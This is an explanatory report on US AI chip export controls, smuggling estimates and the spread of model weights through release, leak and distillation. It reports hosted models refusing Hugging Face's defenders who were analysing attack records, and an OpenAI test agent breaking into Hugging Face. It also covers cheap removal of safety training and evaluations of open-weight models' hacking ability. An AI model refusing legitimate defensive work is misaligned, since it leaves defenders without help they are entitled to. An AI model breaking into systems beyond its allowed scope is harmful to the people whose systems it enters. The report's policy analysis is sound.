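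Total processing performance (TPP) became the main test in October 2023, with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Like MTOPS, the measure for supercomputers in the 1990s, it takes account of the length of the numbers a chip handles:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying that figure by the bit length gives a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800. The chip performs half as many operations on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same. The 2023 rule set the main threshold at 4,800, with a lower one for chips with high performance relative to their area.

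### Four years of changing rules

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Exporters need licences to send China the fastest AI chips and equipment for making advanced chips |
| October 2023 | TPP becomes the main test, which brings in chips that Nvidia had modified for China |
| December 2024 | Controls extend to HBM and more chipmaking equipment |
| January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, but announces in May that it will not enforce it |
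| April 2025 | Nvidia's H20 needs a licence for China; the government relents in July |
| January 2026 | BIS begins to consider sales of the faster H200 case by case |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts rented computing power, adds five countries and formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule |

The 2022 rule covered only chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia slowed the data connection and lawfully sold the modified chips, the A800 and H800, in China. After the 2023 rule closed that gap, Nvidia designed the H20, which had a total processing performance (TPP) of only about 2,400 but enough memory bandwidth to run trained models well. According to *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the April 2025 restriction, with the computing power of about 220,000 H100s.

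When the United States allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip. On 8 December 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales of the H200, which McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, calls the most powerful AI chip ever approved for China. The January 2026 rule published in the Federal Register ended the presumption that officials would refuse such sales for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 has about the same TPP as the H100 and nearly seven times that of the H20, which the United States had blocked nine months before the rule.

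Few H200s have reached mainland China. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that about 40,000 had entered by November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* describes the shipments as stalled by regulatory uncertainty while Beijing promoted Chinese chips.

In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its export restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates, but it suspended the change that November. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the suspension in place until 10 January 2027.

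### Renting chips outside China

For most of this period, Chinese companies could lawfully rent the chips they were not allowed to buy. BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. For example, a data centre in Malaysia could import Nvidia chips and let engineers in Hangzhou train a model on them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that Washington may have allowed this on purpose, because it let officials see what Chinese companies were doing, kept business for American firms and preserved the threat of cutting off access later.

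The November 2026 rule narrows this gap by requiring a licence for chips that the exporter knows will help supply more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies from one data centre. In H100s, that limit is:

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Fewer chips are needed to reach the limit if each one is faster. Nvidia's B300 can perform about 13,500 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 54,000, so about 220 of them reach the limit. Either cluster is far too small to train a leading model from scratch in a reasonable time, but it could adapt an existing model or run one for customers.

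The rule also applies when a data centre's owner changes customers after the chips arrive, as Morrison Foerster explains. It also covers American chips inside foreign-made servers. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

Some gaps remain. A Chinese company could apparently stay under the limit by renting a few hundred chips in each of ten unconnected data centres. That would work for running finished models, but not for one large training run, because the chips would have to exchange data constantly. Chips inside the United States are a larger gap. The Carnegie Endowment points out that selling chips to an American data centre with a foreign parent company is still not an export, so BIS has few ways to control who rents them.

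The new licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries targets chips that dealers import there and then send on to China. Most of the largest alleged smuggling cases ran through Southeast Asia. Exporters must report shipments they make under the exemption for American companies. The rule is only weeks old, and nobody has yet measured its effect.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

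Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so the think tank CNAS (2025) extrapolated from known cases. It estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, though the true number could have been from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

In a later study, Epoch AI estimated in two ways how many chips had been smuggled. It first added up the chips that indictments and news reports described as diverted or missing, which came to the equivalent of almost 300,000 H100s by the end of 2025. It then lowered that figure for allegations that might be false and raised it for undetected cases. Its central guess was that investigators detect about a quarter of the trade, but it allowed for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. For the second estimate, it multiplied the number of dealers selling banned chips in China by the volume each was likely to handle.

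The first method gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second about 700,000. Combined, they gave a median of 660,000, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is roughly a third of China's total computing power. The estimated flow tripled between 2024 and 2025.

The two methods agree fairly well, but the second took its dealer numbers from CNAS, so it doesn't independently confirm the earlier estimate. Another group's smuggling estimate, in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, also started from the CNAS figure. Trade statistics offer a more independent check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap of about $3 billion suggests smuggling but doesn't prove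 it, because countries often record the same trade differently and the data don't show which servers held banned chips.

Smuggling at this scale seriously weakens the controls, but they still have some effect on buyers of smuggled chips. According to Epoch AI, these chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Buyers may also have to do without Nvidia's support.

### Megaspeed and the missing chips

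The most disputed case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. Between 2023 and November 2025 it reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more. It rented servers in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal at the time. The dispute is over whether it also sent chips into China.

In late 2025 Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's sites at the American government's request. According to Grunewald, Nvidia found about 86,000 chips and could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia later announced that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of them, but did not publish the number it found. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters that they did not have Megaspeed's servers. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc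 2026) describes import records which, if right, show that Megaspeed kept getting chips after Nvidia says it cut the company off. The records do not show where the chips went.

Megaspeed denies any smuggling and has said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia all inspected it and found no evidence of illegal transfers (China Money Network, *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny*, 2026). Nvidia has also called the claims "thoroughly investigated and debunked". Yet on 23 November 2026 BIS moved to put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion. BIS did not state in the rule that any diversion took place (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026). American and Singaporean investigations were still open then, according to Liang's *Megaspeed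 on US blacklist* (2026).

On 8 December federal prosecutors charged three people with diverting Nvidia servers to China on behalf of Megaspeed, its customers and others, including some with ties to the Chinese military. The defendants include Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro. The charges do not accuse Nvidia or its chief executive, Jensen Huang, of direct involvement (Oreskovic 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). No court has yet tested the allegations, and Megaspeed is not a defendant.

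Prosecutors had charged Liaw and two others over the Super Micro servers earlier in 2026. They alleged that servers worth $2.5 billion went to a company in Southeast Asia that passed most of them on to China, although the indictment expressly traced only $510 million worth there. Grunewald adds that the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, while all of Thailand, where the buyer reportedly operated, had a few hundred. A licensing officer could have compared those figures before the servers were shipped.

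The new charges also affect the national estimate. Epoch AI treated Megaspeed and the buyer in the Super Micro case as separate companies and added their missing chips together. If some of the same servers passed through both schemes, Epoch AI's total of known allegations is too high.

### How much computing power each country has

Estimates of China's share of AI computing power differ mainly in what they count. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports a study of customs records and domestic production that found that 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. ChinaTalk included smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad, and estimated China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range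 1.8 to 4.8 million), or roughly 14 per cent of a world total of about 20 million.

The controls caused only part of this gap. American companies have also spent enormous sums on data centres, and CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes export controls as half of a strategy whose other half is building more at home. But Chinese companies bought $18 billion worth of H20s, a deliberately weakened chip, in about a year. They would presumably have bought many more chips, and faster ones, if they could have.

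Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips make up almost half of China's AI computing power. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, Rhodium Group calculates that strict enforcement against smuggling and remote access, along with an end to H200 sales, would give the United States twelve times China's computing power in 2027, rather than six.

### Huawei's output

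Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips and its main alternative to Nvidia. Epoch AI expects it to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Because each is much slower than Nvidia's current chips, they would add up to only 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the performance of the H100, which first shipped in 2022.

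Other estimates are similar. The Hudson Institute cites a calculation by the Institute for Progress, another think tank, that Huawei will make 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced computing power as the United States in 2026. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) reaches a more alarming conclusion, that China's existing lithography machines can almost certainly print millions of high-end processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) this year.

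These findings are compatible, because Huawei's worst shortage is in memory. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of the chips Huawei makes in 2026 use foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that it stockpiled or smuggled, half use ordinary, slower memory, and only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM. If Huawei could use only Chinese HBM, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

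These shortages are some of the best evidence that the controls work, because each has a traceable cause. Huawei's leading chip of 2025 contained dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea, and the rules now try to stop Huawei from getting either. Huawei's Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, so it fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC. Epoch AI expects that disadvantage to last until at least 2030.

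### Published methods that save chips

A country that can't get enough chips can also find ways to train models with fewer. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a technical report on its V3 model, which it had trained on 2,048 H800 chips in about two months. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the final training run would have cost around $5.6 million. That figure leaves out salaries, earlier research and failed experiments, but the run was still very cheap for a model of its quality.

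Much of the saving came from using only part of the model at a time. V3 has 671 billion weights, also called parameters, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each piece of text. A common approximation for the work of training is:

operations = 6 × parameters in use × pieces of text

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text), which works out to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. V3 uses only some of its parameters to process each token, and using all of them would have taken 18 times as many operations. The real reduction in computation is less than 18-fold, because a smaller model that used all its parameters could have matched V3's performance.

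DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. Since TPP multiplies speed by number length, a chip with a given TPP can perform twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones, so this method can get up to twice the work out of a chip without changing its legal status. DeepSeek's engineers also had the chips exchange data while calculating, which partly made up for the slower connections Nvidia gave the H800 to satisfy the 2022 rule.

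Other methods reduce the number of chips needed to run a finished model. According to SemiAnalysis, Chinese companies handle many users' requests together and split the work between two groups of chips. One group processes the user's question, which takes a lot of calculation, and the other generates the answer, which takes fast memory. Huawei has designed a version of the Ascend 950 for each task. The version for processing questions does not use HBM, which leaves more of the scarce memory for the chips that generate answers.

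Publication makes these savings available to everyone, including American companies with far more chips. A published method lets a Chinese developer build a model of a given quality sooner, but it also lets the leading companies build a better one. Publication therefore weakens the controls more if their aim is to keep China below a fixed level of ability than if it is to stay ahead of China.

### What the gap means in time

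A sixfold lead in computing power does not mean a six-year lead in AI. If both countries' effective computing power, counting better methods as well as more chips, grows by the same factor each year, then:

lag in years = log(lead in computing power) / log(yearly growth factor)

If the annual growth factor is 5, a sixfold lead amounts to about 1.1 years and a twelvefold lead to about 1.5 years. Doubling the lead through strict enforcement would therefore add only about five months. With slower growth, the same lead would amount to more time.

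The actual lag between models looks even shorter. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) rate China at parity in AI models but the United States and its allies dominant in semiconductors. The parity rating is generous to China, because the best openly released Chinese models were still some months behind the leading American ones in late 2026. The calculation above assumes that each country relies on its own training runs, but Chinese developers can also learn directly from American models.

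Computing power also limits how many experiments a company can run and how many customers it can serve, which a comparison of the best models doesn't show. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote much of its own to research. These complaints may partly be excuses, but they are supported by SemiAnalysis's report that using Huawei's chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model.

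### Whether controls speed up China's chip industry

Critics argue that the controls have given Chinese firms a reason to make replacements for American chips and a market to sell them in. According to The Cipher Brief, the controls bought time but also created a separate Chinese industry outside Western influence. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and others argue that selling to China would keep Chinese developers dependent on American products.

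The controls have probably increased Huawei's sales, but Beijing seems determined to replace American chips whether or not it can buy them. It had been subsidising its chip industry for years before 2022. When Washington allowed the H20 back on sale, Beijing discouraged companies from buying it, and it has done much the same with the H200.

The critics have a stronger case against the controls on chips than against those on the equipment for making them. A ban on Nvidia's products sends customers to Huawei, while the limits on lithography and memory keep Huawei from filling their orders. The ban's effect on Chinese industry therefore depends on whether the equipment controls keep working. ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* describes the whole dispute as one about how soon AI will become decisive and how soon China can make its own chips.

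The table shows the American lead in computing power in 2030 under Rhodium Group's scenarios for that choice, as a multiple of the computing power available to Chinese companies.

| American policy | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser, with Chinese companies renting through American cloud providers | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement, with no H200 sales | 17 | 5 |

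The US lead is larger under strict enforcement in both columns. Even if strict enforcement caused China's production to grow rapidly, the United States would have a lead of 5, the same as under a looser policy with slow Chinese growth. On these figures, the argument that strict controls backfire is weak for this decade. It could be stronger for the 2030s, when a Chinese industry that had survived the controls might be selling chips to the rest of the world.

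The value of a few years' lead depends on how AI develops in that time. According to Rhodium Group, one camp, which includes Anthropic, believes that AI may soon build its own successors and give the leader a decisive advantage. If so, even five extra months could matter a great deal. Huang's side expects gradual progress, which would make a short delay worth less and lost sales matter more.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's special chips for China made up about 15 per cent of its sales while they were legal, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge after the April 2025 restriction on the H20. The lasting loss may be less than 15 per cent of sales, because Nvidia has often had more orders than TSMC could fill and could sell to other customers instead. It may also be more, because Chinese companies would have bought full-speed chips if the rules had let them.

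## How AI model weights spread by release, leak and distillation

Chip controls can slow the training of an AI model, but they do much less about a model that already exists, because its abilities are stored in a file. The file holds the model's weights, and its size is easy to work out:

size in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight / 8

In July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, published one of the largest files of model weights, for its 2.8-trillion-weight model Kimi K3. At 4 bits per weight, the file would take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive and takes about three hours to download over a one-gigabit connection.

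A model's weights reach outsiders when the developer publishes them or when someone leaks or steals them. A rival can also reproduce some of the model's abilities without the weights through distillation, which means training another model on the first one's outputs.

### What a copy is good for

A company that hosts a model on its own machines can watch for misuse, ban users and repair its safeguards. It permanently loses these options once it releases the weights, because other people can then run copies on private systems, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute.

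Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can also change them. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a little more training can undo this. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an experiment in which researchers broke an OpenAI model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. They used the company's paid service for adapting models, so hosted models are vulnerable too. But a host can close that service or screen the examples, and nobody can do either once the weights are on someone else's computer.

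Hardware is the main thing a user still needs. Just holding Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes in memory would take 18 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, according to Commey. Smaller models need far less. The smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, which many home computers have. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less earlier.

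People without the hardware can rent it. AISI estimated that a long simulated cyberattack would cost about $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. Users also need the skill to set up the software, choose a target and recognise when the model is wrong. A copy of a large model is therefore less immediately useful than a copy of PGP was, but far more useful than the drawings of a centrifuge.

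### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion weights. It offered the weights to researchers who applied for them, under a licence that barred commercial use. On 3 March an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a link that let anyone download them. Someone then proposed adding the link to Meta's instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub, saying this would save the company bandwidth.

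Meta sent takedown notices to websites that carried the weights or tools for downloading them, and kept giving approved researchers access. It could not reach everyone who already had the files and was sharing them directly with others. Within about a week the programmer Georgi Gerganov had released software that ran the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop, partly by storing each weight in 4 bits.

Two US senators wrote to Meta in June to ask how it had assessed the risks. In July Meta released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, which almost anyone except the largest technology companies could download and use commercially. The leak may have encouraged the release by showing how much outside programmers would do with the weights. But Meta also had business reasons to publish, since a widely used free model could weaken rivals that charged for theirs.

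The leak was not civil disobedience by Rawls's definition. Whoever posted the link stayed anonymous and never publicly defended the act, much like the person who leaked the RC4 cipher in 1994. They also defied a company's licence, not a law they wanted to change, since no American export rule dealt specifically with model weights in 2023. Shawn Presser, who posted a download script under his own name and publicly disputed Meta's takedown notice, came closer, but he was objecting to Meta's copyright claim. An employee who published export-controlled weights, gave their name and waited for the police would fit Rawls's definition much better, though the release would be just as permanent.

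### China's open-weight releases

*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists four key open-weight releases from 2023, all by Meta or the French company Mistral. Nine of the ten it lists from January 2025 to August 2026 are Chinese. The most famous is DeepSeek's R1, a model that works through problems step by step. DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025 under a licence that lets anyone use, alter or sell it. Alongside R1, the company released six smaller models that ordinary machines could run.

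The later releases came closer to the best American models. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it appeared in November 2025, but still behind the leading American ones. In June 2026, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored near the top American models. Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* describes how this undermined a consensus among Western analysts that Chinese models were at least six months behind. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July under a restrictive licence, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. The licence can restrain companies that fear a lawsuit, but it is unlikely to restrain criminals.

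Chinese companies have several reasons to give their models away. The government promotes open-source communities at home and abroad, and a free model can win users from competitors. Customers who download the weights also supply their own chips, which helps a developer that doesn't have enough chips.

American export law gives officials little power over these releases, because the developers are Chinese and the EAR mostly exclude published information. The US government considered banning open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). China may restrict some exports itself. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the Chinese government proposed in October to ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and to restrict tools for finding software vulnerabilities.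 Such a rule would be hard to apply to a general coding model that can also find vulnerabilities.

### How distillation works

The developer of a new model, called the student, sends many questions to an existing model, the teacher, and records the answers. It then trains the student to produce the same answers. Language models write one token at a time, so training adjusts the student's weights to reduce:

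loss = average of −log(probability the student gives to the teacher's next token)

If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 0.1, the loss for that token is 2.3. If training raises the probability to 0.8, the loss falls to 0.22. Over many examples, the student learns ways of solving problems as well as particular answers.

Distillation saves effort because the teacher model has already found good answers. A developer training a model from scratch to solve hard problems may have to check many attempts at each one. The student model still needs its own basic training, which takes a lot of computing power, and it learns only what the teacher's outputs show. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University spent less than $600 to train the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples generated with an OpenAI model. The result followed instructions much better than the original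 LLaMA model.

Developers often distil their own models, as DeepSeek did to make the six small versions of R1. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model, which the leading American companies forbid in their terms of service. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had done this. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using fake accounts to collect answers from its Claude models. When tests showed Kimi K3 well behind the leading American models at hacking, the AI news site The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain the gap.

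In material published with a *Nature* paper in September 2025, DeepSeek denied copying the reasoning of OpenAI's models to build R1, but acknowledged that the web pages it trained on contained many answers generated by those models. A developer can therefore train on some of a rival's output without opening an account with that rival. Outsiders can't easily judge how much distillation contributed to any Chinese model, because the best evidence for the accusations is in account records held by American companies, which compete with the companies they accuse.

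Hosts have responded by closing suspicious accounts and hiding some of their models' written reasoning. In September 2025 Anthropic also barred companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operate. These measures make distillation harder, but a determined buyer can use resellers or spread its questions over thousands of accounts. Hosts can't remove the risk entirely, because answers that are useful to customers are also useful for training other models.

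### Control 4E091 on closed weights

In January 2025 BIS made its only attempt so far to put model weights on the Commerce Control List. The AI Diffusion Rule added an entry, Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091, for the weights of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. DeepSeek had trained V3 with about 3.3 × 10^24, or one-thirtieth of the threshold, so a developer with efficient methods could have built a very good model that the entry did not cover.

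The entry did not apply to published weights. An American company could have put a model online without a licence, but might have needed one to send the same file privately to a customer in India. BIS reasoned that, for the time being, the benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks. It also meant not to control closed models that were less powerful than the best open one. This resembles the lower bound that Goodman's group proposed for supercomputers in the 1990s, since both exempt what foreigners can get anyway.

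Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. The entry stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until the rule that Morrison Foerster describes removed it on 19 November 2026. It was never in force long enough for anyone to measure its effect. Even if fully enforced, it would not have stopped distillation, because the teacher's weights never leave the host.

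### The tests of Kimi K3

Four days before Kimi K3's weights came out, the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which reports two tests of the model's hacking ability. One test used 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser, and the model had to turn each flaw into a working attack. The worst outcome for the victim was arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. The other test used a simulated company network with about 20 computers. Breaking all the way through it requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

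| Result | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws that led to arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on the network, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on the network, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model at hacking. It scored 32 per cent on the browser test, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, and got six steps further on the network. The browser test gives credit for partial progress. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it attempting the attacks. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it a way in.

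The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one, because nobody was defending it and the designers had deliberately left a path through. The comparison also understates one advantage of Kimi K3 for an attacker. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) notes that the institutes switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less help from those models than the scores suggest.

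### Training a model to be worse at hacking

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the company's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, as Kimi K3 with much more training. Its hacking ability rose steadily during that training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general data and security tasks among the model's practice problems. This is also evidence that a developer can produce a skilled hacking model through its own training, whatever it may have distilled from others.

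Moonshot removed this material from the version it planned to publish, but kept ordinary coding tasks. AsiaOne reports that Moonshot's stated aim is to avoid publishing a model that is better at hacking than any existing one. To measure the effect, Moonshot tested how well its models could exploit recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. A version trained with the material solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, the released version 81 per cent and Kimi K3 33.3 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

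The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but the published model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor. A user who wanted a model better at hacking could download DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7 per cent on the same test. Someone with enough chips and skill could also train K3.1 Pro on the missing material.

Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published by Britain's AISI on 8 December, found that the model matched Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. AISI compared them on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the old one, and neither model completed the hardest.

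### How far behind open-weight models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time from the day a publicly available closed model first reached a given score to the day the weights of a model with the same score became public. The scores come from a general index of ability compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

| Model | Weights published | Lag in days |
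|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 |

These figures don't show the lag shrinking steadily, since Meta's 2024 model was almost as close as Kimi K3.1 Pro. The lag also grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, and 93 days had passed since a closed model first matched it.

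Most other estimates are somewhat longer. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla estimates 4.4 months based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. For hacking, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months for open-weight models of 2025. In December, it judged that the gap had "broadly held". Epoch AI's October estimate for hacking was six to seven months.

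The choice of tests explains some of the disagreement. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models are further behind in hacking than in general. CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2, which matched a closed model from four months earlier at hacking and one from six months earlier overall. All these comparisons leave out the stronger models that companies keep for their own use, so they understate how far the best open-weight model is behind the best model in existence.

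### Who waits longer when a developer withholds a model

An American company that declines to publish a model may therefore keep the model's abilities out of general circulation for only a few months. To examine who is delayed, Commey applies the delay formula from the Cold War example separately to two groups. The first is sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, who can steal weights, distil a hosted model or buy access through intermediaries. The second is defenders, including small organisations and volunteers who maintain widely used software, who often lack those routes.

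In his baseline, adversaries find an adequate substitute at a rate of 0.95 per year and defenders at 0.70, which gives average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. These rates are illustrative assumptions, not measurements. Commey then adds up each group's time with access and gives less weight to later years, using a discount rate d:

discounted years of access = r / (d × (r + d))

Here r is the group's rate of finding a substitute. With Commey's discount rate of 0.35, adversaries get 2.09 discounted years and defenders get 1.90. Adversaries get more whenever their r is higher than defenders', whatever the discount rate. If the developer published the model at once and everyone could use it immediately, both groups would get 2.86, so defenders would gain more from publication than adversaries.

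This result alone does not favour release. A third group, opportunistic attackers, would hardly look for a substitute if the developer withheld the model, so publication could give them nearly the full 2.86. Even if adversaries gain less time than defenders, they may do more harm with the model than defenders can prevent. Defenders can also have the shorter wait, because a hospital with a contract for a hosted model may get access sooner than a criminal gang.

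Commey compared four policies with these other effects included. Under his baseline assumptions, the best policy was to give selected defenders the model about 1.7 years before everyone else, and immediate release with safeguards was a close second. Permanent restriction came third, and release with minimal safeguards came last. Permanent restriction was best in 18 per cent of the 2,048 other combinations of assumptions he tried. That share fell to 8 per cent when he narrowed the range of assumptions and rose to 32 per cent when he widened it, so it reflects how much the result depends on the assumptions, not how likely restriction is to be the right policy.

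The measured lags suggest that the baseline waits are too long for many current AI abilities. If a comparable open-weight model appears within four to seven months, adversaries and defenders who can run it wait no longer than that. The difference between the two groups then depends mostly on who has the hardware and skill to use the model.

### The argument from irreversibility

A developer that withholds a model can publish it later, but one that publishes can't take it back. Judge Warren and the Fifth Circuit gave similar reasons for blocking the hydrogen-bomb article and the gun files. The case for waiting is strongest when nobody knows how dangerous a model is, because a few more months of tests may change the decision. Commey's model includes this irreversibility as an extra one-time loss from release. If that loss is large enough, restriction is better however quickly adversaries find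 substitutes.

The argument is strongest for the first open-weight model to reach a dangerous level and much weaker for the next, because withholding the second leaves the first in circulation. Moonshot's principle only partly addresses this, because it compares K3.1 Pro with closed models, whose hosts can refuse requests and ban users. K3.1 Pro offers similar abilities without those controls, and AISI found that K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach its level on the new networks.

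Restriction can also do harm that is hard to undo. In July 2026 an AI agent from one of OpenAI's internal tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Hugging Face's security team wanted AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, but commercial hosted models refused because the records contained real attack code. The team completed the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Commey warns that this one case doesn't show how often hosted models refuse defenders, and a host could create an emergency service for them without publishing any weights.

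Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that systems which stop one attack can go on to stop millions. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a group that studies AI risks, calls this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. He points out that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, while a hospital can't. Epoch AI's October study of the Firefox browser supports his point about speed. Epoch AI used the open-weight model GLM-5.3 to examine security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. For six versions, the model turned the fixes into working attacks, at about $1,000 each.

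A delay of a few months therefore protects people only if defenders use it. Commey gives the chance that a selected defender finishes installing protection before an adversary finds a substitute and before a planned public release:

chance = m / (m + r) × (1 − e^(−(m + r) × t))

Here m is the defender's yearly rate of finishing, r is the adversary's rate and t is the head start in years. With his illustrative rates of 2.5 and 0.95, a four-month head start succeeds about half the time. Even an unlimited head start would succeed only 72 per cent of the time, because some adversaries would find a substitute first. If defenders worked twice as fast, a four-month head start would also succeed about 72 per cent of the time.

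## The June 2026 order on foreign access to hosted AI models

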